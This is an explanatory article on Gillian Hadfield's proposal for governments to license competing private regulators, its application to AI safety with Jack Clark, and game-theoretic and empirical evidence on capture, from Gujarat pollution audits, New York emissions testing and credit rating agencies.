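# Hadfield's superregulation: governments licensing competing private regulators

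## How the model works, from Rules for a Flat World to AI

Superregulation is a proposal for splitting regulation between governments and licensed private organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, set it out in 2017. A government would decide what results it wanted from an industry, such as a maximum accident rate on the roads, rather than write detailed rules. It would license several private regulators, for-profit or non-profit, to work out how to achieve those results. Every firm in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its requirements, and a regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence. In 2019 Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer OpenAI, applied the idea to artificial intelligence under the name "regulatory markets". The drafters of a California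 bill, SB 813, have since borrowed parts of it.

### Rules, outcomes and self-regulation

Governments mostly regulate by prescribing what a firm must do, or what its product must be like, and punishing violations. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of Canada's toy rules, under which a soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer knows exactly what it must do to comply, but such a rule works only because someone already knew which test separates a safe toy from a dangerous one.

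In outcome-based regulation, a government sets the required result and lets the regulated party decide how to achieve it. Hadfield (2019), in *More Markets, More Justice*, gives an example from environmental law, where a government may set an acceptable level of pollution and let a factory choose which technology to use to stay below it.

Under self-regulation, an industry sets and enforces its own rules. American lawyers do this through their bar associations, whose rules of professional conduct have long barred nonlawyers from owning law firms. Hadfield blames those rules for keeping practices tiny and wasteful. She cites one software company's billing data, in which lawyers at small firms were paid for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day.

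### What Hadfield thinks is wrong with law

Hadfield's case for superregulation starts from a complaint that applies across industries. In *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), she argued that legal systems built around the nation state had become too slow, too costly and too closely tied to national borders for a complex global economy. When Google launched YouTube in more than a hundred countries at once, for example, it faced conflicting national laws on copyright, censorship, advertising and much else. Hadfield concludes that the world needs a better way of producing law, which she sees as infrastructure that trade cannot do without, while critics of regulation usually conclude from such stories that there should be less law.

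Jao (2017), in *Remaking Our Legal System for a Better Tomorrow*, traces Hadfield's book partly to her interviews with the general counsel of companies like Google, Apple and Cisco, who told her that legal systems no longer did what their companies needed. Those companies have an interest in cheaper compliance, so their testimony supports the complaint about cost better than it supports any particular remedy.

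Her 2019 article in *Daedalus* offers an explanation of how law got this way. In 1852 the gold miners of Jackass Gulch, California, governed their claims with six simple rules. Mining law now fills volumes, and most other law has grown similarly. Hadfield attributes this to a lack of feedback. She argues that lawyers and judges produce rules in a closed system, hear mainly from other lawyers, and lose nothing when the public finds the rules unusable. A phone maker, by contrast, loses customers if its product is too confusing. If the lack of feedback is the problem, one remedy is to make rule writers compete for customers too.

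Hadfield (2017) named the arrangement in *Superregulation*, a paper for a New York conference that June. She presented it as an extension of outcome-based regulation in which the government becomes "a regulator of regulators". The government still sets the target, but licensed private regulators compete for clients and design the means of reaching it.

### The licensing cycle

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), first released in December 2019, gives the fullest account of the mechanism and supplies most of its vocabulary. Clark and Hadfield call the firms that a government wants regulated "targets". The superregulator is the government body that licenses the private regulators and checks their results.

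The cycle begins when the government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve. These can be numbers, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Clark and Hadfield argue that the scheme is legitimate because officials answerable to voters choose these outcomes through ordinary politics and administration, and private regulators decide only how to achieve them.

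Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods can deliver the outcomes. The superregulator licenses more than one in each field, and their methods may have little in common. Hadfield imagines a city that wants safe housing and fair handling of disputes between landlords and tenants. It could license one regulator that monitors the condition of flats and tenants' finances for early signs of trouble, another that waits for complaints and settles them through an online system, and a third that spends its money on improving relations between the two sides.

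Targets must buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. Their contract, backed by government authorisation, gives the regulator power to impose requirements and collect fines. The regulator need not rely on written rules. For example, Clark and Hadfield suggest that a regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the data the cars produce and use machine learning to identify behaviour that raises the risk of a crash.

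Regulators compete on cost and method. Clark and Hadfield explicitly rule out competition on how far regulators meet public goals. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield described this competition as a constrained optimisation problem. In symbols, each regulator looks for the method *m* that minimises *c(m)*, subject to *q(m) ≥ q\**, where *c* is the cost to its clients, including both the fee and the expense of complying, *q* is the outcome the superregulator measures among those clients, and *q\** is the level the government demands.

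Under the formula, a regulator gains nothing from its licence by doing better than *q\**, so the basic design secures only a minimum. Clark and Hadfield suggest adding an incentive to exceed it, through published comparisons that safety-minded customers could act on, or a period of exclusive access to part of the market for a regulator that raises the standard. The formula also means that if the superregulator measures *q* badly, the easiest way for a regulator to cut its fees is to regulate less.

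So the model depends mostly on its last step, the audit. The superregulator measures results among each regulator's clients and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. In banking, it might randomly sample transactions from one regulator's clients and count how many involve money laundering. For pollution, Hadfield would have each regulator show that levels stay under the threshold "across all of the factories it regulates". Even in this simple case, a government would have to decide whether that means every factory or the average, since several clean factories could offset a very dirty one in the average.

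The threat to revoke a regulator's licence must also be credible, so its clients need other regulators they can switch to. Clark and Hadfield therefore want limits on market share and rules that make switching easy. They concede that such a market is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a given type of AI. They also insist that no regulated company may control a regulator, formally or informally, but these companies pay the regulators' fees, so there is an obvious risk of capture.

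An additional layer of regulators may not mean more bureaucracy, because those regulators can specialize. Hadfield compares them to a brake manufacturer that supplies many carmakers and so can become very good at making brakes. The superregulator should also have less to do. Clark and Hadfield picture it overseeing perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

### How it differs from self-regulation and from auditing

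Superregulation differs from self-regulation in who designs the controls. When European law gave people a right to have certain search results removed, it left search engines to judge the requests. Google estimated in 2016 that its internal panels were deciding close to 600 claims a day. Under superregulation, a separate company, which Clark and Hadfield call Search Oversight Inc., would design the procedure, and Google would have to submit to regulation by that company or one of its licensed rivals.

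Existing private regulators usually either have no competitors or regulate only companies that choose to be regulated. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit, oversees American securities brokers, but the government has granted it a monopoly. Several bodies offer competing standards for well-managed forests, but a paper company can ignore them all. Hadfield considered the United Kingdom's system for legal services the clearest working example of her model, though she admitted that parts of it were not yet very competitive.

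An auditing programme for medical devices comes closer to superregulation. Since 2017 it has let a manufacturer satisfy regulators in several countries with a single private audit. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States were taking part when Clark and Hadfield wrote. The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, and officials audit the auditors, partly by watching them work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, by which time 14 auditing organisations had full or probationary recognition. Clark and Hadfield treat the programme as promising and related to their proposal, and its growth shows that firms will use a market in private oversight when it spares them duplicate inspections. They wrote that it was too early to judge whether the audits worked. The auditors also check compliance with standards that governments set. They can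 work faster or charge less, but they cannot replace a poor standard with a better one, as private regulators could under superregulation.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who designs the method | Who checks the firm | Can the firm choose its overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rules | Government | Government | Government | No |
| Outcome-based regulation | Government | The firm | Government | No |
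| Self-regulation | Industry | Industry | Industry | Rarely |
| Medical device audits | Government | Government | Private auditor | Yes |
| Superregulation | Government | Private regulator | Private regulator, whose results the government audits | Yes |

### Carrying the model to AI

Clark and Hadfield say that AI regulation must be as smart as the systems it covers, that industry alone must not dictate it, and that it must work across nations. The licensing cycle would address the first requirement by using profit to draw engineers and investment into regulation, the second by keeping governments in control of the outcomes, and the third by letting a private regulator hold licences from many countries at once.

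Clark and Hadfield put most of their effort into the argument about investment. The US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. These figures, which Clark and Hadfield call coarse, compare public and private research in general and do not directly measure spending on regulation. Their argument about people is stronger. Those who best understood how AI systems fail already worked for the companies building them, and a market for regulation would give them a reason to leave and start their own firms. Clark and Hadfield name OpenAI's safety and policy team as a possible start-up of this kind. Both had ties to the AI industry. Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019 and at its rival Anthropic by the time of the later paper, and Hadfield's curriculum vitae (Hadfield 2026) lists her as senior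 policy advisor to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023.

Clark and Hadfield's worked example concerns commercial drones. The deep learning models in these drones are open to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that the model misreads it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers very slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and the model labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. Other researchers fooled models they had no access to, or did so by changing the physical surroundings. Defences existed when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but researchers kept breaking them. No official could have written an equivalent of the toy-fabric test for these models, because nobody knew what that test should be.

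A government would start by choosing an agency and an outcome. The agency could be the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American civil aviation, or a city government. Clark and Hadfield lean towards a new, purpose-built body, partly because of the FAA's record with Boeing. The outcome could be a limit on how often attacks on drones in service succeed. The measured rate would include only attacks that somebody noticed, which is a good reason for the agency to also use performance audits and case studies, as Clark and Hadfield suggest.

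Private regulators would then apply for licences, from each city if cities were in charge. Suppose Los Angeles licenses Regulator A and San Francisco licenses Regulator B. If each city recognises the other's licence, a delivery company flying drones in both needs only one regulator. The law would require anyone selling or using commercial drones to ensure that the models in them came from a developer under a licensed regulator. The duty has to apply to the developer too, since a company that only flies the drones may be unable to change the model.

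The regulator does the technical work. It might keep a collection of attacks that it never shows its clients and test every model against them before deployment. It might also license machine-learning engineers or help clients with adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks as it learns. Such training was expensive and could make drones worse at their jobs, so regulators would win clients by finding protection that cost less and reduced performance less.

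The agency would collect data from each regulator, run audits and stage its own attacks. It could compare one regulator's claims about what was feasible with what the others had achieved. It could also cap market shares and require a regulator that lost a client to give that client's test sets and results to the client's new regulator. A regulator with a good record could apply for a wider licence to cover other kinds of model or other aspects of drone safety.

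Clark and Hadfield's hypothetical example includes a second way to set up the system, in which drone companies form a consortium that authorises the regulators until a public agency takes over. This would be easier to start because it needs no legislation. But it would begin as self-regulation, and they include nothing that would compel the consortium to hand over its powers.

### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

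Hadfield and Clark first circulated the successor paper in 2023 and published it in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. They propose the same mechanism but argue for it differently. Governments had begun to regulate AI by then, and Hadfield and Clark could say what they thought those regulations lacked.

They call one gap the technical deficit. The European Union's AI Act and the voluntary framework of the US standards agency NIST both call for developers to identify and reduce risks, but neither specifies how to measure a harm or how much risk is acceptable. A law may require a system to be "fair", but statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Governments have looked to private standards bodies to fill in the detail. But under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, a business sets its own objectives and documents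 its progress towards them, so each business still decides how to measure harm and how much risk is acceptable.

China complicates this diagnosis because it shows that a state can write numerical tests for AI quickly. A Chinese standard from 2024 requires developers of generative AI to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark reply that no one yet knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of the systems, and that Chinese regulators can intervene inside companies in ways that Western regulators cannot.

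Hadfield and Clark use the term "democratic deficit" for leaving political choices to private bodies that voters cannot remove. They do not object to private standards in general. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, and the goal of preventing riverboat explosions was uncontroversial. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and courts and legislatures exist to settle such disagreements. Yet a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization sets out statistical measures of bias, and the public must pay to read such documents. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them.

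Regulatory markets would address both gaps by having governments choose the outcomes and private regulators work out how to achieve them. This division is clearest where the outcome is easy to state but hard to achieve, such as reducing crashes. It is less clear for fairness, which can be measured in several ways. If choosing among those measures is a political act, the government has to make the choice when it writes the outcome, and it will need much of the technical knowledge that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

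The paper also shows how the model could work across countries, using an imaginary market in facial recognition. Seven private regulators try to make sure that the technology treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one puts cases before jury-like panels of ordinary people. Canada licenses all seven. Japan distrusts the juries and licenses the other six, while the United Arab Emirates distrusts audits of training data and licenses only the other four. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, and one that hires a data auditor can sell in two. Each country sets its own demographic targets, and none has to sign a common rulebook. By contrast, Hadfield and Clark point out, an effort begun in 1992 to harmonise medical device rules had failed after some twenty years.

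Their other new example is closer to current worries about AI. It concerns the danger that someone will use a frontier model (one of the most capable available) to make a biological weapon. Developers already pay outside groups to attack their models in search of weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Under the proposal, a government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its testing justifies "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make a model significantly helpful to would-be bioterrorists outside government. A panel of experts inside the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as the science changed. The required outcome would therefore depend on expert judgement, which a government without such experts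 could not provide. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets might ease the problem of recruiting technical staff into government but would not remove it.

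## What theory says about capture and measurement

In superregulation, companies choose and pay their own regulators. Critics argue that this invites capture even if nobody takes a bribe. A company will usually prefer a lenient regulator to a strict one. A regulator that inspects less closely needs fewer engineers, so it costs less to run. Leniency is also hard to detect, because a badly inspected company looks much like a well inspected one until something goes wrong. A regulator that relaxes its standards can therefore charge less and attract clients, and its rivals must follow or lose business.

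AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to recent proposals for licensed AI auditors. It instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own capital.

Clark and Hadfield anticipated the problem. They point out that companies already capture government regulators through lobbying, campaign finance and control of the information regulators need. Their main reply is that leniency would be unprofitable, because a regulator keeps its licence only if its clients achieve the required outcomes. The government would also set the rules of the market, including rules against collusion and conflicts of interest. Rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated. A regulator licensed in many countries would also find it harder to capture five or six governments than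 one. However, Clark and Hadfield admit that each government might leave oversight to the others.

This reply assumes that the government can measure the results of each regulator's clients before much harm occurs, and that it is willing to shut down a regulator that powerful companies like. Clark and Hadfield largely accept this. They write that without strong oversight, private regulators "may only 'compete' by lowering their standards".

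### What a regulator has to lose

The threat of losing a licence is only as strong as the future profits that the licence brings, and competition reduces those profits. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studied a similar problem with a certifier that tests products for quality. A new producer arrives in each period, and the certifier can offer it a top rating in return for a bribe. Consumers discover the true quality after buying, and never again trust a certifier that lied. The certifier stays honest if

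*δ(1 − 2f)(f − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ λ(1 − f)*

Here *f* is the certifier's fee, *c* is the cost of a test, and *δ* is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. The left side is the value of future honest business. The right side is the largest bribe a producer would pay, multiplied by *λ*, the fraction of the bribe's value that the certifier gets.

Suppose, for example, that testing is free, bribes lose none of their value and the fee is 0.25, on a scale where the best product is worth 1. Honest work then earns an average of 0.125 per period, while a bribe can be as high as 0.75. A certifier with the whole market stays honest if *δ* is at least 0.86. If five certifiers share future business equally, each needs a *δ* of at least 0.97. Strausz concluded that honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier has the whole market, and that honesty may require a higher fee than a monopolist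 would normally charge.

Under superregulation, a government needs several regulators so that it can close one and still rely on the others, and Hadfield wants competition to lower their costs, but both reduce what a dishonest regulator stands to lose. Large fines might offset this. Strausz also thought that actual capture was fairly rare among commercial certifiers, so reputation evidently helps keep them honest. But the consumers in his model always find out when a certifier has lied, and a government overseeing AI regulators may not.

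### Bounties and vigilant payments

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how a government should pay private regulators if it cannot tell good from bad. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better.

The model has two populations, 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. A government outside the game sets the payments. A high-quality regulator invests in tools and staff and has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator invests nothing and catches none. Before any government payment, the high-quality regulator loses 1 and the low-quality one breaks even.

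In Bova and colleagues' model, companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. Each company sees which type of regulator it faces before deciding how to behave. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means safe only under a high-quality regulator. In the case they worked through, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time and safety costs 1. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, the company must slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

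In the model, two safe companies under a low-quality regulator get 49 each and two unsafe companies get 30 each, but a safe company racing an unsafe one loses and gets −1. Under a high-quality regulator, that safe company gets 39 on average, because the regulator often slows its rival, while two unsafe companies get about 25 each. A high-quality regulator therefore makes safety the better choice whatever the other company does.

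Strategies spread by imitation. A player compares itself with a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's strategy with probability *1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))*, where *Δ* is the peer's payoff advantage and *β*, set at 0.02, controls how strongly that advantage affects the choice. Players very rarely try a new strategy at random, so one strategy usually takes over a population before a player tries another. This leaves six possible states, one for each combination of regulator type and company type. Bova and colleagues calculated how much time the system would spend in each.

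They compared two payment schemes. Let *r* be a regulator's profit before payment, *p* its chance of catching an unsafe company, and *g* the payment for each company it regulates.

- **Bounty incentives** pay a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. It expects *r + gp* when its companies are unsafe and *r* when they are safe.
- **Vigilant incentives** pay every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. It expects *r + g* when its companies are safe and *r + gp²* when they are unsafe. The square presumably reflects the need to catch both companies in a race.

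With *g* set at 1.2, the regulators' payoffs are as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because of the conditionally safe companies. When a regulator invests in quality, these companies start behaving safely, so the regulator catches nobody, collects no bounty, and loses 1 however large the bounty is. Regulators learn not to invest, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

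Vigilant incentives reward regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour. When companies are conditionally safe, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a low-quality one must return the payment and earns nothing. In general, the payment must exceed the extra cost of being a high-quality regulator, which is 1 here. Even then, some regulators remain low-quality. If companies happen to become always safe, a regulator can save money by cutting its investment, and unsafe behaviour can then return.

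*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the later journal version, reported that spending more on bounties did not help and that mixing the two schemes weakened the vigilant one. Reducing the number of regulators from 50 to about ten made no difference, but having only about ten AI companies weakened the benefits. The second result matters for frontier AI, which has few developers.

A licence that the government can revoke resembles a vigilant payment, because a regulator keeps earning fees unless the government finds that it has failed. In this respect the model supports Hadfield's design. But Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could act as a bounty if it gave the best ratings to regulators that reported the most violations.

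Bova and colleagues also compared the market for private regulators with direct regulation by a government that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies when the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. Private regulators did this less often because they stopped investing when they could not deter anyone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, since it assumes that a public agency would always regulate at full strength. The private regulators' advantage also mattered less when the model included harms to people outside the industry. With such harms worth 20 per cent of the social benefits of faster AI, the market did much more good and overregulation became a smaller concern.

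### What the model leaves out

The model does not test the capture argument because it leaves out bribes and collusion and assigns companies to regulators, so a regulator cannot win clients by being lenient. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company racing for a large prize might offer a regulator more than the government could. They suggest that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators in a market, but a company that can choose its regulator needs only one willing to collude.

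The model also assumes that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed something. If it discovered only a fraction *m* of these failures, a low-quality regulator with conditionally safe companies would keep *g(1 − m)* on average, and investing in quality would pay only if *gm* were greater than 1. With *g* at 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 per cent of failures. If it discovered only a tenth of them, the payment would have to be more than ten times the extra cost of good regulation.

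Later models support the emphasis on regulators' incentives but do not settle the question of capture. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) includes users as a third population alongside developers and regulators, and the regulators' incentives again matter. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models as the players and leaves competition between regulators to future work.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which concerns AI models that audit other AI models, draws on an older result about games in which one player decides whether to cheat and another decides whether to pay for an inspection. In equilibrium, a heavier fine makes inspections rarer but doesn't reduce cheating, which depends on the inspector's own costs and rewards. A private regulator is a separately paid supervisor. The paper notes that such a supervisor can make the threat of inspection credible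 but also creates an opportunity for collusion.

### Measuring rare harms

Even a government determined to punish bad regulators has to identify them, which is difficult when the harm is rare. If incidents occur at a rate of *x* per trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is *(1 − x)^n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on *x* of about *3/n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A regulator would therefore need about 3,000 trials without an incident to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one incident occurred, it would need about 4,700 trials.

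If each release of a frontier model counts as one trial, a regulator with ten clients that each release four models a year would need 75 years, or 3,000 trials, without an incident to prove that its clients met the standard. Each of its competitors would need its own 3,000 trials. With the same number of releases, a regulator whose clients had incidents at ten times the permitted rate would still have about a two-in-three chance of a year without one.

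This also makes vigilant payments much harder to use. If the government learns of a regulator's failures only when they cause an incident, and only one failure in a hundred does, then *m* is 0.01 and the payment would have to exceed a hundred times the extra cost of good regulation.

The problem is much smaller for common harms. Self-driving cars make thousands of trips a day, and a bank handles far more transactions, so a government could compare regulators in those industries fairly quickly. Incident rates are less suitable for licensing regulators of frontier AI, where the worst harms may be rare and too serious to wait for.

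Hadfield and Clark can answer this, because the required outcome can be a principle that experts apply, as in their bioweapons example. Bova and colleagues also recommend proxy measures, including estimates of how often regulators catch unsafe behaviour.

Proxy tests need much less data. An agency could plant 50 known faults in test models and see how many a regulator finds. If the regulator found 30, the agency could estimate the regulator's detection rate at between about 45 and 75 per cent, which would be enough to distinguish a serious regulator from one that does almost nothing.

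But the planted faults might not resemble the dangerous ones. Regulators could also learn to find the faults the agency likes to plant, or help their clients pass the test without making them safer. Clark and Hadfield themselves mention carmakers whose software detected emissions tests and adjusted the car's performance to pass. Proxies also return to government some of the work that superregulation was meant to remove. An agency that chooses the tests is deciding what good regulation looks like, and it has to keep revising that decision as the technology changes.

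### Whether governments know enough to judge

A government that knows too little to write rules for AI may also know too little to judge the private regulators it licenses. This is a serious objection because the government's lack of expertise is one of the main reasons for adopting superregulation.

The best reply is that judging can be easier than designing. A transport agency can count crashes without knowing how to build a self-driving car. A superregulator could also concentrate its experts on a handful of regulators, compare their methods and listen to their complaints about one another. These advantages shrink when the outcome is hard to observe. To judge whether a red-teaming company's tests can show that an AI model won't help someone build a biological weapon, an official needs to understand both the tests and the attacks they might miss. Comparing regulators would not help if they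 all missed the same attack.

Bova and colleagues say that vigilant incentives require a government that understands cutting-edge AI and can monitor companies independently of their regulators. They describe the market as a complement to government regulation, so adopting it would not spare a government from building that capacity. The government might still need fewer experts than it would to regulate every company directly. But for rare and severe harms, those experts would need to understand the technology about as well as the regulators they were judging.

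## What happened when other industries used private regulators

Governments already license private firms to inspect factories, test cars and audit manufacturers, and the inspected company usually pays. Unlike Hadfield's private regulators, most of these firms don't design their own rules, but they face the same temptation to please their clients. Researchers have measured how often they give in, and one team ran an experiment to see what would stop them.

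### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, created a system of private environmental audits. A factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor that filed false reports.

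The audits were nonetheless close to worthless. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for one, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the results. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them only as a formality.

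Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, about half of the plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random, while the rest went on hiring their own. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of these auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

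Among the plants that hired their own auditors, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system, in which plants did not hire their auditors, cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly when the client had not hired them, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

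These findings cast some doubt on superregulation. Under Gujarat's old system, as under Hadfield's, companies chose and paid their overseers, and the government could take away an overseer's licence. The experiment improved matters partly by removing companies' choice of overseer. But it also added a regular check on the overseers' results, which Clark and Hadfield consider essential.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally repeats the measurements, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee but no supervision can take a bribe. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right. The accuracy bonus, like the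 vigilant payments in Bova and colleagues' model, did not depend on how many violations an auditor reported.

The board adopted much of the new system. In January 2015 it introduced random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), the research funder that supported the trial. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, also credits the trial with the reform. Adoption doesn't prove that the audits stayed accurate, since a permanent scheme has to work without researchers supervising it.

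In the market for carbon offsets, where companies pay for projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere, the companies being inspected still select and pay their auditors. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) covers an article in *Science* by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, who concluded that auditors cannot vouch for projects under this arrangement because of both financial incentives and unconscious bias. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes their related study of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Because they studied only known failures, their sample can show that auditors let bad projects through but not how often auditors judge projects correctly.

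### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a testing station raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after Bennett and colleagues accounted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each rival turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

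Bennett and colleagues had good reasons to attribute this to leniency. Facilities that tested only their own fleets had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when there were more facilities nearby. Competition also had much less effect where the test was harder to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer before the test, but the computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, but later cars could have only one. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

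Licensing and inspection did not prevent it. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every garage. It suspended 109 licences and revoked 66, fewer than one in a hundred.

New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages could not attract customers by charging less, so they were more tempted to be lenient. Hadfield's regulators, by contrast, could compete on price, but so could the auditors in Gujarat, and their prices fell below the cost of doing the job.

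The garages also risked losing more than the test fee when they failed a car. Servicing and repairing a single car can bring in over $2,000 a year, and owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return for the next year's test. A private AI regulator that sold its clients other services would have a similar conflict of interest. Clark and Hadfield suggest that their drone regulators might help clients train safer models, so a government would need to decide whether to allow this.

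New garages, many of which soon closed, became lenient much more readily than established ones when they had rivals nearby. Clark and Hadfield hope that start-ups will supply much of the new regulation, but a start-up badly needs its first clients and has little reputation to lose.

### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. Fitch, a smaller agency, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded.

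In industries where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. By one estimate, where Fitch's share was fairly small, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was fairly large, they were only 2.2 times as likely to default.

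Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation in Strausz's model, that competition leaves an agency with less future profit to protect. Borrowers could not refuse an unflattering rating, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all taxable corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid.

This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. It might have grown fastest where ratings were going to deteriorate anyway. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and demand for debt or industry profits. Accounting data also predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so the companies had not become harder to judge. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using their own correction for the way Fitch's market share might depend on the industry.

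Later evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings, which supports Hadfield's emphasis on oversight.

Competition can also improve private judgements. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which a second agency's arrival made ratings of insurance companies more informative, and other research in which competition had good effects on the analysts who forecast company earnings. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, and the forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. By contrast, a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to test, and the company being rated pays for it.

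### Clark and Hadfield's own cases

Clark and Hadfield discuss four arrangements that resemble parts of their model. They regard credit ratings and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as failures, and medical device audits and British legal services as more promising.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who paid? | Did the overseers compete? | Who checked them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | No public body | Borrowers | Little: two agencies dominated | Almost nobody |
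| Boeing 737 MAX | Government | Boeing | No | Government, through spot checks |
| Medical device audits | Governments | Manufacturers | Yes | Governments |
| Legal services in England and Wales | Parliament | Lawyers and law firms | Very little | Legal Services Board |

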